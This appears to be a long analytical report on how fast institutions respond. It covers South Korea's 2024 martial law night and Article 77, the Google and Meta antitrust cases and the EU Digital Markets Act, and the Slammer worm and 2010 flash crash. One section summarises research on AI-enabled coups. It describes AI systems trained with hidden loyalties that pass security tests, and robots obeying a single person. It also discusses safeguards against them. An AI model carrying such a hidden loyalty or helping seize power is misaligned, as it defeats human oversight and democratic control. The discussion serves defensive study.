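Most of the times below come from *2024 Martial Law in South Korea* (Yun, 2024). The time of the commander's appointment comes from the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law. The count of lawmakers around midnight comes from the Associated Press article *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024).

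| Time | Minutes since the address | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:28 p.m. | 0 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11:25 p.m. | 57 | The army chief, Park An-su, becomes martial law commander |
| 11:48 p.m. | 80 | Helicopters land special forces at the National Assembly |
| About midnight | 92 | More than 150 lawmakers have reached the assembly |
| 12:34 a.m. | 126 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
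| 12:47 a.m. | 139 | The speaker opens the session |
| 1:02 a.m. | 154 | Lawmakers vote 190–0 to end martial law |
| 4:27 a.m. | 359 | Yoon announces that he will lift it |
| About 4:30 a.m. | 362 | Martial law formally ends after a cabinet meeting |

Park's first decree banned all political activity, including the assembly's. About 1,900 police tried to seal off the grounds, so some lawmakers, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. Parliamentary staff barricaded the doors and windows to keep the soldiers out.

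### A response agreed in advance

Article 77 of the constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or similar emergency. It also requires him to lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members ask him to (Library of Congress, 2024). The assembly has 300 members, so 151 votes were enough. Opposition parties had enough votes on their own, with 192 seats, but 18 members of Yoon's party joined them.

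Having the response set in advance removed most of the usual delay. Lawmakers knew about the move immediately because Yoon had announced it himself. They didn't have to negotiate over what to do or who would lead, and only had to reach the chamber. In this respect Article 77 resembles the automatic halts that stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast, although lawmakers had to get past soldiers to trigger it.

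The rule is also weak because it relies on the president to comply. Nobody at the assembly could make Yoon do so, and he let almost three and a half hours pass after the vote. The rule also gives anyone planning a self-coup a reason to close the assembly. Officers who drew up a martial law plan in 2017, during an earlier president's impeachment trial, considered arresting lawmakers to keep the assembly from reaching a majority.

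### Coups as coordination contests

The troops could easily have overpowered the people in the building. Whether soldiers use such force often depends on what they expect other soldiers to do, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on coup attempts in Ghana. He argues that most officers want above all to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess which side the others will join.

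Suppose an officer counts being on the losing side as a loss of 100, and supporting a coup he dislikes as a loss of 10. If he thinks the coup has a chance p of succeeding, his expected loss is 100(1 − p) + 10 from joining and 100p from opposing it. He joins once p is above 55 percent. An officer who likes the coup as much as the first dislikes it joins once p is above 45 percent. Anything that raises p from 40 to 60 percent will therefore lead both to join, even though they disagree about the coup.

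Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain before their opponents can do the same. Singh calls this "making a fact". This is why plotters so often seize a broadcasting station early, although it has little military value.

Yoon began with a large advantage because he was commander-in-chief and had spoken first, on national television. But he did not keep control of what people saw next. The decree put all media under military control, but Rising and Kim report that the army took no immediate steps to enforce it. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the assembly for nearly 23 minutes and asked citizens to come and help lawmakers get in. Reporters broadcast the events that followed live.

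The broadcasts saved the lawmakers time. A member who could see dozens of others climbing the fence had good reason to follow, since going alone would have meant risking arrest for nothing. The broadcasts also helped bring out thousands of people, who got lawmakers past the police and slowed the soldiers.

Many soldiers and police officers were also slow to act. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told the special forces commander and others to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there", but they didn't do it. In its verdict, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to how passively the military and police carried out their orders.

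The 190–0 vote then showed everyone at the same time which side was winning. Security forces began leaving the building within minutes, more than three hours before Yoon agreed to lift martial law.

Singh's theory fits these events well, but there is little evidence about what the soldiers believed. Some may have held back because they thought the orders were illegal, or because they did not want to hurt civilians, and would have done the same if Yoon had looked certain to win.

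### The rule and the plotters' mistakes

Yoon might also have failed because he planned badly. The court that convicted him of insurrection in 2026 found that the plan was not highly sophisticated and noted efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

The timing supports the court's view. Yoon went on television 80 minutes before the first helicopters landed, which gave his opponents a long head start. Plotters usually try to take important buildings before making an announcement. Secrecy probably caused part of the delay. Yoon told the prime minister and nine other cabinet members his plan only just before the address, and he did not explain the details to the general who was to command martial law. An officer in the capital's defense command later testified that he had refused the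 helicopters permission to enter restricted airspace, which delayed them by about 40 minutes.

Those 40 minutes may have decided the outcome. Without them, the special forces would have landed at about 11:08 p.m., when far fewer lawmakers had arrived. Even with the delay, soldiers were in the building for 28 minutes before the vote. If they had removed 40 of the 190 members, the remaining 150 would have been one vote short.

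The rule can do little when troops obey orders, as an earlier case shows. South Korea's constitution already had a similar provision in May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan's faction extended martial law to the whole country. The assembly was due to meet on 20 May to discuss ending it, but soldiers blocked the entrance and no vote took place. A week later, the army crushed an uprising in Gwangju.

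Without Article 77, the lawmakers who reached the chamber in 2024 would have had nothing quick to vote for. The next fastest remedy was impeachment, which needed 200 votes, and the same assembly took eleven days to find them. Article 77 was therefore probably the most important tool the assembly had, though it worked only because the lawmakers had about two hours to use it. They had that time partly because Yoon made mistakes, which another president could avoid, and partly because his soldiers were reluctant, which a president would find much harder to plan around.

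### Removing the president

Yoon remained president and commander-in-chief after he lifted martial law. Yun noted on 6 December that some people feared Yoon would declare it again. A first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away. On 14 December the assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85 (Human Rights Watch 2024), which suspended his powers at once.

The Constitutional Court could then take longer. It heard 16 witnesses and removed Yoon unanimously on 4 April 2025, 111 days after receiving the case. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong compares this with 63 days in the 2004 impeachment case and 91 in the 2017 case. A fast provisional step had allowed time for a slower one, as in the Gulf in 1990, when a small force quickly protected Saudi Arabia while a larger one assembled.

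A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He says he is innocent and that he declared martial law to warn the public of a crisis. Both sides appealed, and prosecutors again asked for the death penalty. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to Yoon Min-sik's *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (2026), in The Korea Herald.

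In a separate case, prosecutors accused Yoon of having drones sent over Pyongyang, hoping North Korea would respond and give him a pretext for martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the High Court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) dates the flights to around October 2024, about two months before the declaration.

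Some lawmakers were already suspicious in September 2024, when they asked Kim Yong-hyun, the nominee for defense minister, at a hearing whether Yoon was preparing for martial law, since Yoon was giving key military posts to men from his old high school. Kim dismissed the suggestion as "false propaganda". The High Court later sentenced him to 23 years in prison as well.

### Could AI make a coup faster?

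Yoon needed other people to cooperate at every stage. His defense minister, the head of military counterintelligence and the commander of the drone unit all took part in the drone operation, and any of them could have refused or disclosed it. On the night of martial law, he needed soldiers to drag lawmakers out of the chamber.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also discusses the paper in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how people stage coups without AI.

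Their argument bears on time in two ways. One is that preparation could stay secret for much longer than in South Korea, where odd appointments gave lawmakers something to ask about. An AI company's leaders could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, and those systems might pass every security test and enter military service long before anyone used them in a coup. Officials with exclusive access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan a coup or prepare cyberattacks, and few colleagues would be able to find out.

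The coup itself could also be faster. Military robots built to obey one person would need no briefing and would not hesitate at a barricade. If Yoon had had such robots inside the assembly at 10:48 p.m., 20 minutes after his address, Article 77 would still have been in force, but hardly any lawmakers would have been there to use it. Crowds and live broadcasts would also have had less effect, because they work by changing what soldiers expect or are willing to do, and the robots might not respond to them. Yoon's opponents could then have influenced only the people he still needed, such as civil servants and the rest of the army.

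Most of the safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose would have to be in place before a coup attempt. They want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If a hidden loyalty affected only one supplier's machines, the others could still resist.

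Some of this would be difficult, because a well-hidden loyalty may show up only in the situation it was made for, which testers would have to guess. Building military AI to obey the law instead of its commander sounds like a closer equivalent of Article 77, and such a system should have stood down at 1:02 a.m. But until then, the system might have helped seal off the assembly, because the Constitutional Court did not rule the declaration unlawful until four months later. Many of the soldiers held back without waiting for a ruling.

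Many experts doubt the scenario itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools, two of which disagree with part of the scenario. One expects AI to take over much human work without giving any single actor the military means to defeat all the others. The other expects AI to become that powerful but doubts that anyone could control it, so people who used it to seize power might soon lose that power to the AI.

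The first objection is stronger against a war between states than against a coup, because plotters don't have to defeat a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed in their barracks, so a fairly small number of loyal machines might be enough. It also matters whether the plotters' opponents have AI of similar quality, which depends partly on how far one developer can get ahead. The second objection would deter plotters only if they believed it.

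Another, more practical objection is that armed forces buy equipment slowly, and anyone attempting a coup will need many people to cooperate as long as people still do most of the guarding and fighting. This gives governments some time to adopt the safeguards. The objection is weaker for a president like Yoon, who already commands an army and would need machines only for the few tasks his soldiers might refuse.

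## Antitrust law and the growth of Google and Meta

In late 2020, American antitrust enforcers sued Google over internet search and Facebook (now Meta) over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Each case took about five years to reach judgment, whereas South Korea's parliament reversed martial law in six hours. Google lost but kept nearly everything it had built. Meta won, mainly because a competitor had emerged before the case came to trial. Both cases are on appeal.

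### How platforms consolidate

Social networks have strong *network effects*, meaning they become more useful to each person as more people join. People who joined one in 2010 wanted the network their friends used, and advertisers wanted the one with the largest audience. *Tipping* occurs when users and suppliers gather on one platform because most of the others are already there.

Suppose newcomers choose between two networks, and having all their friends on the same one is worth 10 points to them. If the leader has a share s of all users and its rival has the rest, the leader's size gives it an advantage of 10 × (2s − 1) points. A rival whose product is better by 2 points will attract newcomers as long as the leader has less than 60 percent. Above 60 percent they choose the leader in spite of its worse product, which raises its share and makes the next newcomer's choice easier. At 90 percent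 the rival's product would have to be better by 8 points. (The example assumes that people join only one network. Many keep several free apps on their phones, and this weakens tipping, because they can try a new app without leaving their friends.)

Search engines depend less on friends and more on data, since each query and click helps the engine learn which results people wanted. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes a "flywheel" in which more queries lead to better results, which attract more users, and advertising to those users pays for further improvements. Google also used some of its advertising revenue to pay Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, phone carriers and others to make Google the default search engine on their devices and browsers, a setting many users never change, though they can.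 These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

A platform can also buy rivals while they are still small. In February 2012, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an email quoted by Dataconomy that "what we're really buying is time". He thought buying Instagram, Path, Foursquare and similar companies would give Facebook a year or more to absorb their features before anyone else came close to their scale. Facebook bought Instagram that year for about $1 billion.

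### The case against Google

| | Google search | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed conduct | Exclusive default deals, for more than a decade | Purchases of Instagram (2012) and WhatsApp (2014) |
| Complaint | 20 October 2020 | 9 December 2020 |
| Trial | September to November 2023 | April to May 2025 |
| Ruling | 5 August 2024, against Google | 18 November 2025, for Meta |
| Remedy | Opinion of 2 September 2025, judgment of 5 December 2025 | None |
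| Complaint to final judgment | Just over five years | Just under five years |

American law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep one by means other than competing on the merits. Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken this rule in two markets, general search and the text advertisements shown with search results. Google's contracts reserved the best positions on phones and browsers for its search engine, which kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve and discouraged other companies from investing in search.

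Choosing a remedy took another 13 months. The Justice Department and the states wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and perhaps later the Android operating system, and to stop paying for defaults. Mehta refused to order either sale, partly because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restrictions. He banned exclusive contracts and barred Google from making its payments conditional on keeping a default for more than a year. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results while they build their own technology.

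The hardest question was whether to ban the payments. Mehta accepted that there were sound reasons to do so. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, had not disputed that Google's money discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. But Apple and others would probably have kept Google as the default without being paid, because their customers prefer it. Google would then have received much the same traffic and saved tens of billions of dollars. Its partners would have lost income they relied on, and Mozilla feared that the loss could put its Firefox browser out of business.

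Google's years of payments to its partners made its gains harder to reverse. A ban on the payments would have hurt the partners before it hurt Google, and Judge Mehta was unwilling to cause that harm. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

The final judgment lasts six years (Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, 2025). Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision to allow payments (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to throw out the whole case, arguing that it won its position by competing on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ.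 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing about how to carry out the existing remedies.

### The case against Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and allowed both. In 2020 it sued Facebook, arguing that the company had made the purchases to protect a monopoly.

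Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not given enough facts to support its claim that Facebook was a monopoly. He let an amended version proceed in 2022. His verdict in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) depended largely on timing. The law under which the FTC sued allows an injunction only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta was a monopoly in 2025, not just in 2012 or when the suit began.

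Whether Meta had monopoly power depended on which apps it competed with. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", which included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta wanted to add TikTok and YouTube. With both included, Meta's apps had about 30 percent of the time people spent in the market. With TikTok but not YouTube, the figure was 54 percent. The Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75 percent of its market.

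Boasberg included TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Facebook and Instagram because people no longer used Meta's apps mainly to keep up with friends. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of their time on the two apps watching videos, largely short ones from strangers that an algorithm had picked, much as on TikTok.

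The judge also had evidence from several tests of what people do when one of the apps becomes expensive or disappears. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds. Among those who used Instagram less, TikTok had the largest relative gain. Its share of the freed time was 2.7 times its earlier share of their phone use, compared with 2.5 times for YouTube and 2.1 times for Snapchat.

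List worked for Meta, but events that were not part of any experiment gave similar results. India banned TikTok in 2020. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook, while use in a comparison group built from similar countries had not changed. Time on Instagram rose by 150 percent, against about 25 percent in the comparison group. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram at least 58 percent more than on earlier weekends.

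The FTC raised a well-known objection to this kind of evidence, the "Cellophane fallacy". A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like competitors. Facebook is free, but the same argument would apply if Meta had already made its apps worse, for instance by showing more advertisements. Boasberg thought the apps had improved and found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the versions from ten years earlier. He accepted that stronger competition might have made the apps better still.

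The FTC has asked the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). In its reply, Meta again stresses that few of the posts people see come from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026).

### TikTok and chatbots as competitors

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, six years after Facebook bought Instagram. It had 93 million monthly American users by September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025. Meta estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who had TikTok spent 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook because of it. Meta copied TikTok's format, adding short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

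TikTok managed this partly because its algorithm chose videos according to what each user seemed to like, so newcomers had something to watch even if they knew nobody on the app. By then, many people had also been out of touch with their Facebook friends for years. The network effect that had protected Facebook in 2012 therefore gave it much less protection against TikTok.

Generative AI has had a similar but weaker effect on search. When the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, there was little sign that AI would matter to the case (Lima-Strong 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). No witness at the 2023 trial described AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies put it at the center of the case. Google estimated that ChatGPT answered about 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, compared with 140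 million for its own Gemini app. Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

This made Mehta's remedies both broader and milder. He extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, so that Google could not use the same kind of deal to dominate AI assistants. But he cited the new competition as a reason to let the payments continue. Investors had once regarded search as hopeless, but they were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might challenge Google. Mehta thought these companies were better placed to do so than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

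That was largely a forecast. In the same opinion, Mehta found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and no new one had entered the market. People still used search engines to reach particular websites and to shop, tasks chatbots did not yet handle well. Google had also put AI summaries into its own results, which had increased its American queries by 1.5 to 2 percent.

New competitors can therefore limit a dominant company's power within a few years, while a lawsuit can fail to do so after five, but nobody can plan when those competitors will arrive. TikTok succeeded because phones, mobile networks and recommendation algorithms had all improved, which might have happened three years earlier or five years later. A government can also remove a competitor overnight, as India did with TikTok.

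### Did the law act too late?

One reading of the Meta case is that competition limited Meta's power before the law could. If a court had separated Instagram from Facebook in 2025, it would have been trying to repair a market that had mostly disappeared. Facebook's purchase of Instagram may also have mattered less than it seemed to. Facebook never bought Path or Foursquare, the other companies in Zuckerberg's email, and neither became a serious threat to it. Instagram might have stayed small without Facebook's money and engineers.

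Critics can answer that Boasberg ruled only on Meta's position in 2025, not on whether buying Instagram had caused harm. If Instagram had stayed independent, it might have competed with Facebook for six years before TikTok arrived, perhaps by showing fewer advertisements or collecting less data. No judgment can make up to users for any competition they lost in those years. Meta still owns Instagram, and Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. The legal test also favors a defendant that can wait. Boasberg's opinions of 2021 and 2022 did not mention TikTok, but by 2025 competition from TikTok was Meta's main defense.

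Both readings are partly right, but they apply to different years. TikTok probably limited Meta's power by around 2020. Its competition is weak evidence about Meta's power from 2012 to 2018, when the purchase would have done most of its damage, if it did any.

The critics have a stronger case on Google. State enforcers told the appeals court that without a ban on payments Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Rivals can now bid for the same default positions, but Google bids with profits from a decade in which they could not. A well-funded chatbot company may be able to match its bids, but a small search engine almost certainly cannot. American courts have also been unwilling to break up large technology companies. Another judge has since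 refused to break up Google's advertising technology business, which leaves the two federal agencies with no wins in three attempts, by the count in Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

Slow courts explain only part of the delay. The judgment came thirteen years after the Instagram purchase, but the FTC took eight of those years to sue, although it knew about the purchase from the start and could have challenged it. Even a trial within a year of the complaint would have come in 2021, when TikTok was already popular, so an easy remedy was probably no longer possible by the time the case began. The FTC could have tried to block the purchase in 2012, when Instagram had about 30 million users, but it would have had to predict that Instagram might one day compete with Facebook.

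### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union tried to avoid this problem by setting the rules in advance. Under its Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission designates companies as "gatekeepers", mainly based on their size. A company normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for a service such as a search engine or app store, and also meets a test of revenue or market value. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of duties. For example, they may not rank their own services above those of others, and they must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove that anyone has suffered harm, the two tasks that took up most of the Meta trial.

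| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 December 2020 | The Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 1 November 2022 | The law enters into force | 23 |
| 6 September 2023 | The Commission names the first six gatekeepers | 33 |
| 7 March 2024 | The duties become binding on them | 39 |
| 23 April 2025 | First fines: Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million | 52 |
| 23 July 2026 | Google's first fines under the law: €890 million in total | 67 |

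So far the DMA has not been much faster than an American lawsuit. The Commission proposed it six days after the FTC sued Facebook, and Mehta had ruled against Google before the first DMA fines. Passing the law and bringing it into force took 23 of the 52 months before those fines, and the Commission won't have to repeat that for the next gatekeeper. But enforcement is also slow. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) covers two breaches, one in search rankings and one in Google's app store. The investigations had been open for more than two years, according to PPC Land's *EU fines Google 890 million euros* (2026).

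South Korea's Article 77 could be triggered by a vote alone. Under the DMA, officials must still show that a company has broken a rule, and the company can keep offering product changes while officials decide whether any of them is enough. The fines also give the company little reason to hurry. The €890 million in fines was about $1 billion, roughly the daily revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2024. The threat of further penalties is more serious, since Google has 60 days to comply and could then face periodic payments of up to 5 percent of its worldwide revenue.

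Most of the early evidence on the Digital Markets Act's effects comes from interested parties. The European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) judges the Commission's own work favorably, crediting the law with giving people more choice and more control over their devices. A&O Shearman's *Two years of the DMA* notes one of the more concrete claims, that more people use alternative browsers now that their phones offer them a list. Rival app stores have also opened on systems that used to exclude them. But PocketGamer.biz's *EU's Digital Markets Act has not yet reached its full potential* reports that the review also concedes that the law has not yet had its full effect and that gatekeepers still resist parts of it.

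Google says that the rules do harm, and that removing some of its own travel features from search results led to far fewer bookings and cost the affected countries tourism revenue (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). Some businesses may well have lost bookings. But a rule against favoring Google's own services is bound to shift some traffic, and a fall in bookings made through Google does not show that people traveled less.

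Lists of alternatives may also work better for browsers than for search engines. Mehta declined to require them in the United States because nobody had shown that they increase competition among search engines. The Commission's review likewise found no clear demand for letting people on one social network reach friends on another. In theory this should weaken network effects more directly than any other measure, since users of a new network could talk to people on existing ones from the start. If few people want it, one reason may be that they already use several apps, or that they now use them mainly to watch posts from strangers.

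In July 2026 the Commission also used the DMA to intervene earlier in a market's development, while people were still choosing which AI assistant to use. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) sets out binding measures that give competing AI services the same access to Android features as Gemini has. A second set requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Mehta had ordered similar data sharing the year before, but only after a trial and a finding of illegal monopoly, neither of which the Commission needed.

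## The Slammer worm and the 2010 flash crash: events faster than people

In both the Slammer worm of January 2003 and the American "flash crash" of May 2010, software acted faster than people could follow and did most of its damage before anyone understood what was happening. Neither event was a bid for power. Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, and the crash grew out of ordinary trading. But they show how a response can come too late when there are only minutes or seconds to make it.

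### How Slammer spread

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Slammer attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software, through a flaw that a security researcher had found in July 2002. Each infected computer sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses.

Code Red, a worm of 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the average infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second early in the outbreak. Roughly 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one packet in 57,000 found a victim,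 and each infected machine found a new one about every 14 seconds. Since the victims started sending packets too, the number of infected machines should have doubled about every 10 seconds.

Slammer's measured doubling time was slightly shorter. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put it at 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. Code Red's was about 37 minutes.

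If infections doubled every 8.5 seconds and growth never slowed, the worm would spread from one machine to all 75,000 vulnerable machines in just over 16 doublings, or about 140 seconds. It would infect the first 1 percent, or 750 machines, in about 81 seconds. Stopping it then would save the other 99 percent, but a minute later every vulnerable machine would be infected.

Slammer's growth slowed because more and more of its packets reached machines it had already infected, and because the packets competed with each other for bandwidth. After about three minutes the infected machines were sending 55 million packets a second, many connections were full, and some networks had shut down under the load. Slammer still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

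The best data on the first minutes came from the University of Wisconsin, which recorded all traffic to a block of unused addresses. Because the worm picked its targets at random, researchers could use this traffic to estimate its spread across the whole internet. The recording failed temporarily after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Because of a programming mistake in Slammer, many infected machines never contacted the monitored addresses. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, so the usual figure of 75,000 is a minimum.

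Network operators responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many were blocking the type of packet that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion, which had disrupted flights, cash machines and an emergency call center near Seattle, but it did nothing to limit the spread because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Luckily, few essential services used the same type of packet, so operators could block it safely. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

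The owners of the infected machines had months to prevent the infection, but only about two minutes to stop it once the attack began. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, and Slammer appeared six months after the researcher found the flaw. Restarting an infected computer removed the worm, because it stayed in memory, but an unpatched machine could catch it again.

### How fast a defense would have to be

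In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues tested two automatic defenses against a worm like this by simulating outbreaks among 360,000 vulnerable machines, about as many as Code Red had infected. *Blacklisting* blocks all traffic from machines identified as infected. *Content filtering* blocks any packet that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sent it. The researchers judged each defense by how far the worm had spread after 24 hours in a bad outbreak, one worse than 95 percent of their runs.

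| Probes per second from each infected machine | Goal | Time to react with blacklisting | Time to react with content filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (Code Red) | At most 1% infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | At most 10% infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | Containment | Not given | 2 minutes |

Blacklisting has to be faster than content filtering because each newly infected machine needs its own entry on the list, whereas content filtering can stop every copy of the worm with a single description of it. In the simulation of Code Red, an infected machine found a new victim about every 20 minutes. If the defense blocks machines sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out; otherwise, it keeps growing.

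Slammer had fewer potential victims than Code Red but sent packets much faster. Its growth rate corresponds to about 830 probes a second in this model. A content filter would have had a little over two minutes to react, and a blacklist about 14 seconds, the time an infected machine took to find its next victim.

These times assume that every network takes part, which was never likely. Against Code Red, filters that started after two hours failed to protect more than a quarter of the machines even when 75 percent of customer networks used them. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5 percent, because those providers carry most of the traffic between other networks. But against a worm sending 100 probes a second, even filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent. Reacting in under a second did not help, because the worm kept spreading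 along the few routes that the filters did not cover.

The simulations therefore show that a defense needs both speed and coverage. Engineers could achieve speed by automating detection. Coverage required many competing companies to agree, before an outbreak, to install compatible filters and trust each other's warnings.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for the "E-mini", a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect against a fall. The federal regulators of these markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report five months after the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of the report's summary.

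Share prices had been falling all day because of the debt crisis in Greece, and the value of waiting offers to buy the E-mini had dropped by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
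| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The company's selling program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the E-mini falls 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, adding only about 200 to their holdings; the E-mini falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts trading in the E-mini |
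| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders are firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and seldom holds anything for long. They bought many of the first contracts, then passed them among themselves, which raised trading volume without bringing in lasting buyers. The mutual fund company's program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price. If investors traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts around until the volume reached 30,000, the program would sell 2,700, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

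By 2:45:28, offers to buy the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The halt lasted only five seconds, too short for most people to make a decision. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* why it could still help. During the halt, traders and their programs could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. Trading then resumed with an auction, like the one that starts each day, which matched the accumulated orders at a single price. The halt stopped sales from setting off further sales and gave buy orders time to build up.

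The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their own systems to pause after a sharp price change. Their staff had to check whether the prices were real, how much they had lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some of their trades. Some feared there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market, and those that switched to trading by hand could follow only a few shares.

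Sell orders kept arriving anyway. Where no real buyer was left, the exchanges matched them with placeholder bids, some as low as a penny. Other shares traded for as much as $100,000 each. More than 20,000 trades were at least 60 percent away from the price a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges agreed after the close to cancel them. The futures exchange had ended the crisis in the E-mini with a pause that stopped everyone at once. The firms' pauses helped cause the crisis in shares because they removed buyers and left the sellers in the market.

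Canceling trades can reverse a fast event after it is over, and it worked because the exchanges had complete records and authority over both sides of each trade. But an investor who had sold at half the normal price had no right to have the sale canceled, and traders who did not know which trades would be canceled had a reason to stop trading when their trading was most needed.

### Disagreement about the cause

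The mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, said it had not meant to disrupt the market. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded from the official report that "there was no one culprit".

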